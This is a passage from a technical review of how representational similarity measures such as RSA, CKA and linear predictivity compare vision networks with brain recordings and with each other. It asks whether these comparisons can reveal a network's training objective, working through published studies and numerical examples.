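If the test pictures are linearly independent enough, which is typical when each picture has more pixels than there are pictures, a ReLU network with any given function can come arbitrarily close to a correlation of 1, or of −1, with any reference matrix, even one from a brain. Theiss and colleagues proved that P(P − 1)/2 − 1 hidden units beyond the minimum are always enough for P pictures. That is five extra units for four pictures, but about 3.3 million for the 2,560 pictures in Brain-Score's first neural dataset. Fewer might be enough, since this number hasn't been proved necessary. Still, a network of ordinary width may have much less freedom to match an arbitrary reference on a large benchmark than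 on a small one.

This also affects the argument that hard tasks force networks towards the same solution. Theiss and colleagues point out that networks usually grow with the difficulty of their tasks, and the extra units add new ways to implement the same function, so a harder task doesn't necessarily leave fewer possible codes. Yamins and Nayebi's theorems avoid this problem by assuming that networks have little redundancy. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many redundant units real networks contain and whether training uses them.

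### Noise and ordinary training

None of this implies that training tends to produce these strange codes. Researchers had to construct them deliberately, and there are reasons to expect learning to produce more orderly ones.

Braun and colleagues looked for advantages that task-specific codes might have. Better generalisation isn't one of them, at least in linear networks, because the error on new data depends only on the overall map W₂W₁. Robustness to noise in the inputs also depends only on that map. Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise in both layers, it adds to the expected error an amount proportional to

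‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + constant

where X contains the training inputs, so W₁X is the hidden activity. Minimum-representation-norm solutions minimise exactly this quantity, and no others do. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, they coincide with the minimum-weight-norm solutions.

In the two-input example, random errors with variance s² in the readout weights add s²(p² + k²c²) to the position network's expected squared error. Since p and c are always 1 or −1, this equals s²(1 + k²), which is s² when k = 0, 2s² when k = 1 and 10s² when k = 3. Noisy weights let some category activity leak into an output that is supposed to ignore category, so the added error is smallest when the network carries no category signal.

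The digit classifiers followed the same pattern. Noise in the weights reduced accuracy faster in networks with rescaled or useless extra units than in the originals. Duplicated units did less harm, because the noise in the copies partly averaged out. Synapses are noisy too, so a similar pressure could favour task-specific codes in the brain. This could plausibly explain why brains and networks have similar codes, but the theorem only identifies which codes best resist this noise. It doesn't show that evolution or learning finds them.

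A more direct reason, in artificial networks, is that the code can depend on the starting weights. When these are large, a network can often learn a task while its hidden activity barely changes, so its code remains largely a product of the random start. Researchers call this lazy learning. Small initial weights usually lead to rich learning, in which the hidden code reorganises around the task. Braun and colleagues obtained their original task-specific code by starting the digit network from small weights. However, *From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) found that in linear networks the relative size of the layers' weights also matters, and a large imbalance between layers can make learning lazy even when the weights are small.

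The training algorithm can also affect which code a network learns. Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, analysed deep linear networks with fixed matrices before and after the trained layers. Almost all of the best solutions have codes that don't match across networks. But stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of training on random batches of data, is slightly biased towards solutions with small gradients. In their idealised model, this bias leads every layer of every network to the same geometry, even when the networks differ in depth and width and receive differently transformed inputs. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, leads to other codes, and so does training without the randomness and finite steps of SGD. Two networks can therefore have the same objective and reach the same error, yet have different codes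 because of a detail of how they were trained. The code could still help reveal the task, because in this model it generally changes when the target labels change.

Experiments on larger networks suggest that training restricts the choice of code. *The Performance Cost of Representational Misalignment* describes more than 60 vision models trained under different pressures towards or away from a reference code. Models pushed away from the codes of pretrained networks or from brain responses did worse at their tasks. An unusual code may in theory allow equally good performance and still be hard for training to reach.

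The evidence from recurrent networks is more mixed. Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, studied thousands of them on memory and decision tasks and found that equally successful networks can differ greatly inside. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes a way to find more solutions by penalising each new network if its activity linearly predicts that of earlier ones. The resulting networks solved the same tasks with different geometry and dynamics. Ordinary training evidently favours some codes, but how strongly varies with the task and the kind of network.

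For a neural benchmark to reveal what a network was trained to do, both the network and the brain area need a task-specific code. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (2022) reports evidence of both lazy and rich coding in neural recordings. In lazy coding, a population mixes many task variables in a high-dimensional code, while in rich coding it mirrors the structure of the task. Researchers therefore can't assume that a given recording comes from a system whose function determines its similarity matrix.

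### From one function to several

When both networks do have task-specific codes of the same type, RSA can show that their functions differ, but not that they are the same. Networks with the same function must then have the same similarity matrix, so different matrices on the same inputs imply different functions. But rotating the targets can change the function without changing the matrix. For example, a network whose two outputs are p and c has the same minimum-norm matrix as one whose outputs are (p + c)/√2 and (p − c)/√2.

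The conditions also imply that networks trained on position should be easy to tell apart from networks trained on category. In the two-input example, the minimum-norm network for each task drops the other variable, and the two networks' RDMs correlate at −0.5. But Xie and colleagues' distance and category networks had similar codes through most of their layers, and training on varied categories made category easier to decode from their spatial networks.

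One likely reason is that the example supplies position and category as separate inputs. A vision network has to extract both from pixels, and the two tasks may share intermediate information such as shape. The theorems cover linear networks with a single hidden layer, which do no comparable extraction. That layer's closest counterpart in a deep network is probably the code just before the output. The theory fits better there, since Xie and colleagues' category networks lost position information near the output.

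The theorems also treat one function at a time, whereas a brain area may serve several. If the two-input network has to report both position and category, its minimum-norm code must keep both inputs, with the same distances as in the k = 1 column of the table. Suppose a brain area has this code because the animal uses it for both purposes. Its RDM correlates at exactly 0.5 with each of the RDMs of the minimum-norm position and category networks. The two networks would tie as models of the area, even though their RDMs correlate at −0.5 with each other. A network that copied both inputs but reported only position would match the area perfectly.

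## How much does the choice of similarity measure hide?

Networks can get the same score on a neural benchmark because their codes are alike or because the similarity measure misses their differences. A measure can also give a high score to unrelated codes.

A similarity measure can miss a real difference between two codes, or it can make unrelated codes look similar. These errors need separate treatment because correcting one can leave the other uncorrected. A measure that responds to more properties of a code may reveal a difference that another measure missed. To detect false similarity, researchers need a null baseline, the score that two unrelated codes of the same size would get by chance.

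### One pair of codes, five scores

Suppose that an object's category c and position p vary independently across a set of pictures, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Two networks represent both, but with different weights:

code A = (3c, p) and code B = (c, 3p)

A linear regression predicts B from A without error by dividing A's first unit by 3 and multiplying its second by 3. The reverse regression predicts A from B just as well, so linear predictivity is 1 in both directions.

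Linear CKA gives a very different answer. Over N pictures, AᵀA has the entries 9N and N on its diagonal, BᵀB has N and 9N, and AᵀB has 3N twice. All the other entries are zero and N cancels, so

CKA = (3² + 3²) / (√(9² + 1²) × √(1² + 9²)) = 18/82 ≈ 0.22

For RSA, take four pictures that combine two categories with two positions, with c and p equal to 1 or −1. The distances are:

| Pair of pictures | Code A | Code B |
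|---|---|---|
| Same category, different positions | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Same position, different categories | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Different in both | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The Pearson correlation between the two RDMs is −0.38, but Spearman's rank correlation is 0.5. Both codes put the pictures that differ in both category and position farthest apart. The rank correlation gives this agreement more weight because it ignores how small the step from 6.0 to 6.3 is. On a measure that counts shared nearest neighbours, the codes score 0, because each picture's nearest neighbour has the same category in code A but the same position in code B.

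These scores are all valid. But if training a network on category tends to enlarge its category signal, the size of that signal is a clue to the training objective, and a regression discards that clue.

Even CKA would not distinguish A from B as models of a brain area that weights category and position equally, since each has a CKA of 0.78 with the code (c, p).

Regression and RSA also largely ignore rotation, so they miss differences in what individual units respond to. In *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, Marvi, Kanwisher and Khosla (2025) showed how much this can matter. They used functional MRI recordings from four people to compare networks to the ventral stream, the dorsal stream and a lateral stream linked to motion and social information. By regression and RSA, the networks resembled all three.

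Marvi and colleagues then broke each system's activity down into 20 components, each representing a group of units or small blocks of tissue that respond together. They repeated the procedure 50 times and counted how often two images produced their strongest response in the same component. When they compared systems by these counts, the networks clearly resembled the ventral stream and were much less like the other two. In simulations, rotating a code lowered its score on the new measure but hardly changed its RSA score.

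This is good evidence that the usual measures had missed a real difference between pathways. It is weaker evidence about objectives. The networks had learned either category labels or self-supervised tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether a network trained on distance would have been closer to the dorsal stream.

### A known network in place of the brain

Researchers don't know which model of a brain area is correct, so they can't use brain recordings to check whether a similarity measure picks the correct one. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, used artificial networks instead of a brain. They had first scored 15 networks against monkey recordings and found that the scores were nearly tied, as usual, with a standard deviation of only 0.016 in IT. Either the architectures were equally good models of IT, or the scoring method couldn't distinguish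 them.

Their test had four steps:

1. Choose a target network from six architectures, which included standard convolutional networks, a recurrent network and a vision transformer.
2. Record 3,000 units from each of its layers while it processes 3,200 images of rendered objects, like those that Brain-Score uses for V4 and IT.
3. Score all six architectures as candidate models of each layer. One candidate has the target's architecture and training images but, in all cases except one, started from different random weights.
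4. Check whether that candidate gets the highest score.

The conditions were easier than in any real experiment, because the recordings had no noise and a nearly perfect model was always among the candidates. Linear regression usually identified the right architecture, but it failed for several layers of three of the targets. For example, a recurrent network called CORnet-S predicted some layers of ResNet-18 better than another ResNet-18 did. A neuroscientist with only those scores would have wrongly concluded that the target had recurrent connections.

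CKA ranked the right model first for every target tested, although some wrong ones came close. The right model's lead became clearer when Han and colleagues used every unit in a layer instead of 3,000. They roughly estimate that sampling a network as sparsely as experimenters sample the visual cortex would mean using 1 to 200 units per layer. The right model is therefore harder to identify from real recordings.

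The images mattered as well. Han and colleagues measured how far the right candidate stood out with an index,

(score of the right candidate − average score of the others) / (sum of the two)

If the right candidate scores 0.8 and the others average 0.6, the index is 0.2/1.4, or 0.14. The index was higher for photographs and rendered objects than for images of texture and noise, even in early layers. The Brain-Score data used for V1 and V2 came from texture and noise images. Those images were designed to test particular ideas about V2, and they may be poor at distinguishing whole networks.

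Identifying the target's broader design was even harder. Han and colleagues compared the scores of 12 convolutional networks and 14 transformers, none identical to the target, to test whether they would reveal which family the target belonged to. The two families' scores overlapped so much that in many layers they did not differ significantly. Comparing only one network from each family could easily have given the wrong answer.

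Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicts recordings from the monkey visual cortex about as well as it predicts another AlexNet trained from different starting weights. A more plausible explanation than equal resemblance is that some systems are easier to predict than others, whatever they have in common with the model. If so, the absolute size of a regression score is a poor guide to similarity.

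All of these tests varied the architecture, so their error rates don't apply directly to training objectives. But regression can miss the right architecture even under such favourable conditions, which undermines the assumption that a correct model would stand out if researchers had one.

### Ties in human visual cortex

In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues used both RSA and linear predictivity to score 47 networks against functional MRI from 19 areas of visual cortex. The recordings came from ten people who watched about 1,100 three-second videos. A network counted as effectively equivalent to the best one in an area if its average score fell within the best network's 95% confidence interval. Most areas had several such networks.

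That rule probably finds too many ties. The interval reflects differences between people, and someone with a weak signal will lower every network's score. Comparing two networks within each person would cancel much of that variation and might reveal differences between some of the tied networks.

As a reference for the networks' scores, Höfling and colleagues also measured how well one person's brain activity predicted another's in each area. By linear predictivity, the best networks did as well as another human brain or better in almost every area. This is possible because a network's activity, unlike one person's recording, isn't noisy. When the researchers averaged the other nine people's activity before making the prediction, which removes much of the noise, the human reference was substantially higher. The networks' RSA scores showed no similar sign of reaching the human level, so whether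 a network appears to match a human brain can depend on the measure.

Of the 47 networks, 26 had designs based on ResNet-50 and had learned different tasks from the same four million indoor scenes. One learned to estimate the depth of each point in a scene, and another to label each point with the kind of object it belonged to. The linear predictivity scores of these two networks differed by no more than 0.01 in any of the 19 areas. A network trained to remove noise from pictures did much worse in posterior inferotemporal cortex, explaining 2% of the variance compared with 9% for each of the other two. The scores could therefore separate some tasks, but not depth estimation from object labelling. Their similar scores are weak evidence that these two networks share a code, because neither explained more than 10% of the variance in any area.

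Höfling and colleagues separated networks that tie by looking at how each area relates to the others. Suppose one person's V1 predicts another person's V1, V4 and MT (a motion area) with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. One network layer scores 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 on the same areas, and another scores 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The layers tie on V1, but the first layer's scores have a correlation of 1 with the human scores, while the second layer's have a correlation of 0 because it predicts MT as well as it predicts V1.

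In the real data, these patterns were very consistent from person to person. No network's pattern resembled a person's as closely as other people's did. Requiring a good match on both the score and the pattern sharply reduced the number of candidates in most areas. In most areas, it also ruled out the V-JEPA networks, which had the highest overall scores. The ordinary scores had therefore missed real differences, which could come from architecture or training images as easily as from objectives.

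A total score can also hide differences within a single area. In *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026) used recordings of eight people who had each seen the same 515 photographs several times. They split the repetitions in half and identified the patterns of activity across an area that one half reliably predicted in the other. They then measured how much of each pattern appeared in predictions made from a network or from another person's brain.

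In some cases a trained network and an untrained one predicted responses in a visual area about equally well but recovered different patterns. Accuracy alone would have suggested that training made no difference. The study covered V1 to V4, where untrained networks already do fairly well, so it doesn't show that the same thing happens in IT.

### Predicting in both directions

Benchmarks usually predict brain activity from network activity. The regression can give zero weight to any unit that doesn't help, so activity with no counterpart in the brain lowers a network's score little or not at all. If code A also had a third unit that responded only to texture, it would still predict code B perfectly, but B would predict only two of A's three units.

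*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2025) used recorded neurons in macaque IT to predict the units of artificial networks. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the experiment used 1,320 images of objects such as bears, faces and cars. Networks that explained about half the variance in IT often contained units that the IT recordings could not predict. Predictions between monkeys worked about equally well in both directions.

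The electrodes reached only a small sample of neurons, so the missing information may have been in the rest. The comparison between monkeys only partly addresses this concern. A similar sample is enough to predict another monkey's recorded neurons, but a network has thousands of units, and some might match IT neurons that nobody recorded in either animal. However, Muzellec and Kar also found that the units IT could predict were the ones relevant to behaviour, which would be surprising if poor sampling were the only reason the other units could not be predicted.

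They report that reverse predictivity depends on the training objective, the number of dimensions in the network's code, and the network's robustness to small, deliberately misleading changes to the image. A low score therefore doesn't identify the objective. The reverse test also doesn't catch every difference that the forward test misses. Without the texture unit, codes A and B predict each other perfectly, so testing both directions still doesn't distinguish them.

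Whether the difference between A and B should count depends on how much healthy brains differ from one another. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) proposes finding the strictest set of mappings that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible, then applying the same mappings between network and brain, in both directions. If some animals weight category three times as strongly as position and others do the reverse, the mappings have to allow for that, and A and B count as equivalent. If all animals weight the two alike, the mappings don't need to rescale them, and A and B count as different.

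Thobani and colleagues compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their training images. Linear regression predicted one network's middle layers from another's only moderately well, because each unit passes its summed input through a nonlinear function. Before that step, the two networks' activity was close to linearly related. A mapping that undid the nonlinearity, applied a linear regression and then restored the nonlinearity predicted the other network much better.

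This mapping also distinguished between layers better. Thobani and colleagues measured how well each method kept layers apart with

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

where a is the average dissimilarity between copies of the same layer in different networks, and b the average dissimilarity from other layers. If a is 0.2 and b is 0.5, the result is 0.6. Matching units one by one did badly because it made even copies of the same layer look different, raising a. A seven-layer network used as the mapping was so flexible that different layers became easier to predict from one another, which lowered b.

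So neither the strictest nor the most flexible measure is the most informative. Thobani and colleagues obtained high accuracy and good separation of brain areas in mice and people as well. But a mapping that is good at telling layers or brain areas apart may not be good at telling training objectives apart.

### Similarity by chance

The opposite fault is easiest to see in CKA. Suppose two networks, each with d units, respond to the same n pictures with unrelated noise. In the numerator of CKA, the products for pairs of different pictures are negative as often as positive, so they roughly cancel. But each picture's similarity to itself is always positive and is about d in both networks, so these n products add about nd² to the numerator.

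The denominator contains the same nd², plus about n²d from the squared similarities between different pictures. The score to expect by chance is therefore close to

nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d)

| Units in each network | 1,000 pictures | 10,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.50 |

With 10,000 units and 1,000 pictures, two sets of random numbers look almost identical. Real networks have lower baselines because most of their activity varies along relatively few directions, but the baseline is still higher when comparing wide layers than when comparing narrow ones.

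Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed this inflation in simulated data for several measures, including RSA. Measures based on nearest neighbours are inflated much less. If each of n pictures has k neighbours, two unrelated codes share on average a fraction k/(n − 1) of those neighbours, however many units the networks have. For 10 neighbours among 1,024 pictures, that is about 0.01.

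Choosing the best layer inflates scores further. Suppose 15 layers have the same true score, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest measured score will exceed the true score by about 0.017 on average. This excess grows slowly with the number of layers tried, which gives deeper networks an advantage.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

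1. Compute the similarity score with the pictures in matching order.
2. Shuffle the order of the pictures in one network, so that its response to a kettle may line up with the other network's response to a calculator. Compute the score again.
3. Repeat this many times, for example 200, and find the cut-off that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Set the calibrated score to (score − cut-off)/(1 − cut-off), or to zero if the original score is below the cut-off.

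If the original CKA is 0.60 and the cut-off is 0.52, the calibrated score is (0.60 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.17. When researchers report only the best pair of layers, they have to select the best pair again for every shuffle, using the same shuffled order in all layers. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result still inflates the score.

Shuffling assumes that the pictures are interchangeable. If a set contains many views of the same few objects, researchers may need to restrict the shuffling to preserve those groups.

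Calibration does not reveal differences that a similarity measure misses. A perfect score stays at 1, so linear regression still cannot distinguish codes A and B. Beating the baseline shows only that two networks respond to the same pictures in a related way. Most pairs of vision networks will beat it, whatever their objectives.

The nearly equal benchmark scores of the distance and category networks probably don't come from chance similarity. Linear predictivity uses held-out images, where an unrelated network's predictions would have about zero correlation with the recordings. Choosing among fifteen layers may have raised the scores a little, perhaps by more than the 0.013 gap between the two networks. But Xie and colleagues tried the same layers of the same architecture for each objective, so the choice shouldn't have favoured either network much.

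The CKA comparison needs more care because layer size can affect the scores. With images of the standard size, ResNet-18 has about 200,000 output values after layer 1 and about 25,000 after layer 4. Without a correction, CKA has a higher baseline in the larger early layers, which could exaggerate how alike the networks are there and how sharply they diverge later. Layer size can't explain why rotation networks diverged more than the others in layer 4, since that layer is the same size in all of them. It also can't explain why category networks lost position information near the output. The divergence is therefore probably real, but a shuffled baseline for each layer would show how much of the early similarity is real.

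### The Platonic representation hypothesis

False similarity has already changed how one prominent result is interpreted. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of the world, even if some are trained on images and others on text. If this is right, the geometry of a network's representations should become a worse clue to its training objective as networks improve.

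Gröger and colleagues repeated the main test on 1,024 pictures and their captions, using 204 pairs of a vision network and a language model. The widest networks had eight times as many dimensions as there were samples. At that ratio, the formula for pure noise gives a chance CKA of 0.89. Larger networks also have more layers to choose from, so both kinds of inflation grow with capability.

The table gives the correlation between each similarity measure and the language models' capability. Procrustes similarity measures how closely one code fits another after the best rotation. Mutual nearest neighbours is the share of each sample's ten nearest neighbours that two codes have in common.

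| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

Much of the apparent convergence in overall geometry came from the size of the networks. Agreement about neighbours remained after correction for size, and Gröger and colleagues proposed a narrower Aristotelian hypothesis, that networks converge on which samples are close together but not on the distances between them.

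In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The nearest-neighbour measure is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two, they built a global measure that also ignores exact distances. For each code, it finds the minimum spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects every sample. It then counts how many links the two codes' trees share.

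After calibration, all 204 pairs shared significantly more links than expected by chance, and the overlap generally grew with capability. You and colleagues then gave less credit for a shared link when its length differed between the two codes. With a fairly strict penalty, the nearest-neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the tree score to 35%. They concluded that networks converge on which samples are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart the samples are.

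The evidence for global convergence is weaker than the evidence about distances. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each sample to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. Codes with matching nearest neighbours therefore share much of their trees automatically. This may help explain why the tree and neighbour scores had a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs.

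Both groups agree that networks differ more in their distances than in their neighbours. The language models and vision networks had very different objectives, so similarity between their neighbours is unlikely to reveal what a network learned to do. Distances may preserve more of that information, but these networks also differed in architecture and training data, either of which could explain why their distances differ.

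## Can comparison with reference networks reveal the objective?

If training affects the distances a network keeps between pictures, researchers should be able to infer a network's training from those distances. To do this, they need to compare the unknown network with reference networks, whose training they already know. The best evidence that such comparisons carry information about training comes from Wu and colleagues, who compared 35 vision networks. All were trained on the same ImageNet photographs, so differences in training images can't explain the results.

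### Six families of networks

Wu and colleagues sorted the networks into six families by architecture and by whether training used category labels. Some of the networks were vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches and learn how the patches relate.

| Family | Networks | Category labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard convolutional networks | 14 | Yes |
| Vision transformers | 4 | Yes |
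| ConvNeXt (convolutional, with ideas from transformers) | 4 | Yes |
| Swin (transformers, with ideas from convolutional networks) | 4 | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | 4 | No |
| Vision transformers | 5 | No |

They recorded the activity in the layer just before each network's output and computed the similarity of all 595 pairs of networks. A measure that picks up a network's design and training should give higher scores to pairs from the same family. To express how cleanly it does so, they used an index called d-prime:

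d′ = (mean similarity within a family − mean similarity between families) / √(½ (variance within + variance between))

Suppose pairs within a family have an average similarity of 0.8, pairs from different families average 0.5, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.1. Then d′ is 0.3/0.1, or 3. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the two sets would overlap much more and d′ would be 1.5.

The table gives the average d′ over pairs of families for seven measures. Soft matching pairs individual units, splitting them when the networks have different numbers of units. SVCCA and PWCCA find weighted sums of units in one network that correlate with weighted sums in the other.

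| Measure | Differences it mostly ignores | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Rotation | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | Order of the units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation | 2.96 |
| Linear predictivity | Any linear reweighting of the predicting network | 2.09 |
| PWCCA | Any invertible linear transformation | 1.55 |
| SVCCA | Any invertible linear transformation | 1.02 |

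The most flexible measures separated the families worst, as one would expect if training affects how strongly a network represents each distinction. But flexibility can't be the whole explanation, because RSA and CKA ignore rotations and still did better than soft matching, which is sensitive to them.

*Measuring the Measures* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2025) had already reported nearly the same values for four of these measures. That paper used the same 35 networks, so it is an earlier stage of the same work and doesn't confirm the result independently. It also reports a figure that is easier to interpret, which is how often a measure gives a pair of networks from the same family a higher score than a pair from different families. This happens about 93% of the time for RSA and about 81% of the time for linear predictivity. With bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a d′ of 3.95 would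 imply more than 99%. The real figure is lower, probably because some families are much more uniform than others, so no single cut-off works for all of them.

The paper acknowledges that its test assumes families should separate. Two families might have converged on the same code, in which case an accurate measure would get a low d′. This matters less for inferring how a network was trained, because a measure that can't separate the families can't help with that even if it is accurate.

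A bigger problem is that these averages mostly reflect architecture. The six families form 15 pairs, of which seven differ only in architecture, six differ in both architecture and the use of labels, and two differ only in the use of labels. Wu and colleagues report that the stricter measures reliably separated the families in those two pairs as well, particularly in the convolutional pair. But the architectures in that pair don't match exactly, because all four label-free networks are ResNet-50s, while the supervised family also includes AlexNet and several VGG networks.

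### Combining the measures

Since each measure picks up something different, Wu and colleagues also combined them with similarity network fusion, a method that biologists developed for merging several kinds of molecular data:

1. For each measure, build a graph in which strong links connect similar networks, and note each network's five nearest neighbours.
2. Update each graph using the average of the others. Two networks get a strong link if the other measures strongly connect their neighbourhoods.
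3. Repeat the update several times, then average the graphs.

Links that several measures support become stronger, and weak links that appear in only one measure fade. The fused similarities had a d′ of 12.42, about three times that of RSA. Averaging the measures separated the families much less well.

The fusion doesn't use the family labels, so it can't have produced this result by sorting networks into the expected groups. But the rise in d′ exaggerates the gain. Repeated smoothing tends to give networks in the same neighbourhood almost equal similarities, which shrinks the variance in the denominator of d′. A fused score can therefore have a far higher d′ without containing three times as much information about training.

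When Wu and colleagues clustered the networks by their fused similarities, self-supervised ResNets grouped with self-supervised transformers rather than with supervised ResNets. For these networks, the training objective influenced the grouping more than the architecture did.

Wu and colleagues describe the self-supervised networks as a single cluster, but they also report that the masked autoencoders (MAE) grouped with ConvNeXt and Swin, which had learned from labels. A masked autoencoder learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The other seven self-supervised networks all learned, by various methods, to give altered copies of the same photograph similar codes. Their cluster therefore probably reflects this shared objective and not just the absence of labels. That is encouraging for inferring objectives, but the same analysis placed the masked autoencoders next to networks with a completely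 different objective.

### Would other pictures give the same answer?

Wu and colleagues repeated the analysis with other sets of pictures and found broadly the same ranking of measures. But on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten categories, the self-supervised networks clustered differently. If the choice of pictures can change which reference network is closest, it may also change what we infer about the objective.

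Ciernik and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, studied this problem with 64 vision networks and 23 sets of pictures, including flowers, satellite images and medical scans. For each set, they computed the CKA of every pair of networks, then correlated these values between sets. A correlation of 1 would mean that the networks' relative similarities did not depend on the pictures.

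The average correlation was 0.756 (standard deviation 0.124), so the relationships usually carried over but sometimes changed considerably. ImageNet agreed relatively poorly with CIFAR-10, which may be why the clusters found by Wu and colleagues shifted.

The training objective was the main factor in how consistent the similarities were. They were most consistent among self-supervised networks and least consistent between supervised networks and networks trained to match pictures with text. Architecture and size made less difference. Ciernik and colleagues also mapped the networks for three of the picture sets. On each map, the networks trained on pictures with text formed a distinct cluster, and most self-supervised networks formed another, but there were no obvious clusters by architecture or size.

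Ciernik and colleagues showed that conclusions about some kinds of network depend less on the choice of pictures, but they did not try to identify what an unknown network was trained to do.

They also warn that the networks' objectives were closely tied to their training data. All 14 networks trained on pictures with text learned from large web collections, and none learned from ImageNet, so their cluster could reflect the captions, the collections or both. This problem is less serious for the other two groups, because 21 of the 30 supervised networks and 16 of the 20 self-supervised ones learned from the same standard ImageNet set.

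As a check, Ciernik and colleagues chose six networks that covered all three kinds of objective in two architectures, ResNet-50 and a large vision transformer. The pattern held in both, so architecture is an unlikely explanation, but the six networks also differed in their training data. Another check showed that training data matter, using four architectures that had versions trained to label objects in ImageNet and versions trained to label places. Although all were trained by the same supervised method, similarities among the place-trained versions were more consistent across picture sets than those among the object-trained versions.

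### Why the neural benchmarks still tie

A neural alignment score measures a network's similarity to one brain area. Comparing the network with 34 reference networks gives 34 similarity scores, so it can distinguish networks that have the same score on a neural benchmark.

Take the ResNet-50 from the earlier example, whose score of 0.405 favoured distance training over category training by only 1.3 to 1. Suppose that we also have one reference network trained on distance and one trained on category. In a late layer, two networks with the same objective have an average CKA of 0.80 and two with different objectives 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both cases. (These numbers are invented.) The unknown network has a CKA of 0.76 with the distance reference and 0.66 with the category reference. If the errors are independent and follow bell curves, the likelihood ratio is

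LR = exp{ [(0.76 − 0.60)² + (0.66 − 0.80)² − (0.76 − 0.80)² − (0.66 − 0.60)²] / (2 × 0.05²) }

The term in brackets is 0.04, and dividing it by 0.005 gives 8. Exp(8) is about 3,000, so the comparison would favour distance training by about 3,000 to 1.

The result depends on which layer is compared. In an early layer, the average similarity might be 0.95 both for networks with the same objective and for networks with different ones. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, so the comparison would give no evidence about the objective. A neural benchmark can omit the late layers in which Xie and colleagues' distance and category networks diverged. Many benchmarks also use linear predictivity, one of the weaker measures for separating families of networks.

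Brain comparisons also miss these differences for another reason. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) showed 22,248 pictures of objects to 162 vision networks. They broke each network's table of similarities between pictures into 50 dimensions, each grouping pictures that the network treats as alike, such as animals or food. Then they measured how often each dimension reappeared in the other networks.

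The half of a network's dimensions most widely shared with other networks predicted recordings from macaque IT better than the other half. Yet removing a rare dimension changed the network's table about as much as removing a common one. A brain score therefore depends more on the dimensions that networks share, while a comparison between two networks depends about equally on shared and rare dimensions.

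The rare dimensions may have nothing to do with the objective. When people looked at the pictures that best represented the least shared dimensions, they found no common theme in 78% of cases. Some of these dimensions may have arisen by chance in a particular training run. Only those that recur in networks with the same objective can help identify it, and finding them requires several reference networks for each objective.

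### From broad paradigms to particular tasks

"Supervised" and "self-supervised" are very broad labels. Telling a distance network from a rotation network is harder, and there is less evidence on problems like it. The most direct evidence is the difference that Hermann and Lampinen found between shape, texture and colour networks.

Even small changes to an objective can produce detectable differences between networks. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained ResNet-50s to name ImageNet categories with nine versions of the loss, the formula for penalising wrong answers. The task and the photographs stayed the same. Measured by CKA, networks trained with different losses were very similar through most of their layers, and consistent differences appeared only in the last third.

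These differences in the late layers were large enough to affect how useful the representations were for another task. Networks trained with squared error classified 77.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and those trained with the standard cross-entropy classified 77.0% correctly. But when the researchers fitted a linear classifier to the layer before the output to identify car models, accuracy was only 15.3% for the squared-error networks and 60.3% for the cross-entropy networks. Two networks can therefore do the same task equally well and still differ in ways that point to their loss function. However, the CKA comparison included only two networks for each loss, too few to estimate how often one could identify the loss of a new network.

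Dwivedi and Roig came closer to comparing particular targets in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning* (2019). They used RSA on 500 pictures to compare 20 networks from Taskonomy, which all had the same ResNet-50 encoder architecture and learned from the same indoor scenes, but were trained on different tasks. These tasks included predicting two-dimensional image properties, predicting three-dimensional structure, and recognizing objects or scenes. Dwivedi and Roig report that networks trained on related tasks had more similar representations.

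They also found that the reference networks could be much smaller. Networks with four convolutional layers, trained on about 10,000 pictures from a single building, gave much the same ranking of task similarity as the full-sized ones. If this holds more widely, building a large reference set would take fairly little data and computation.

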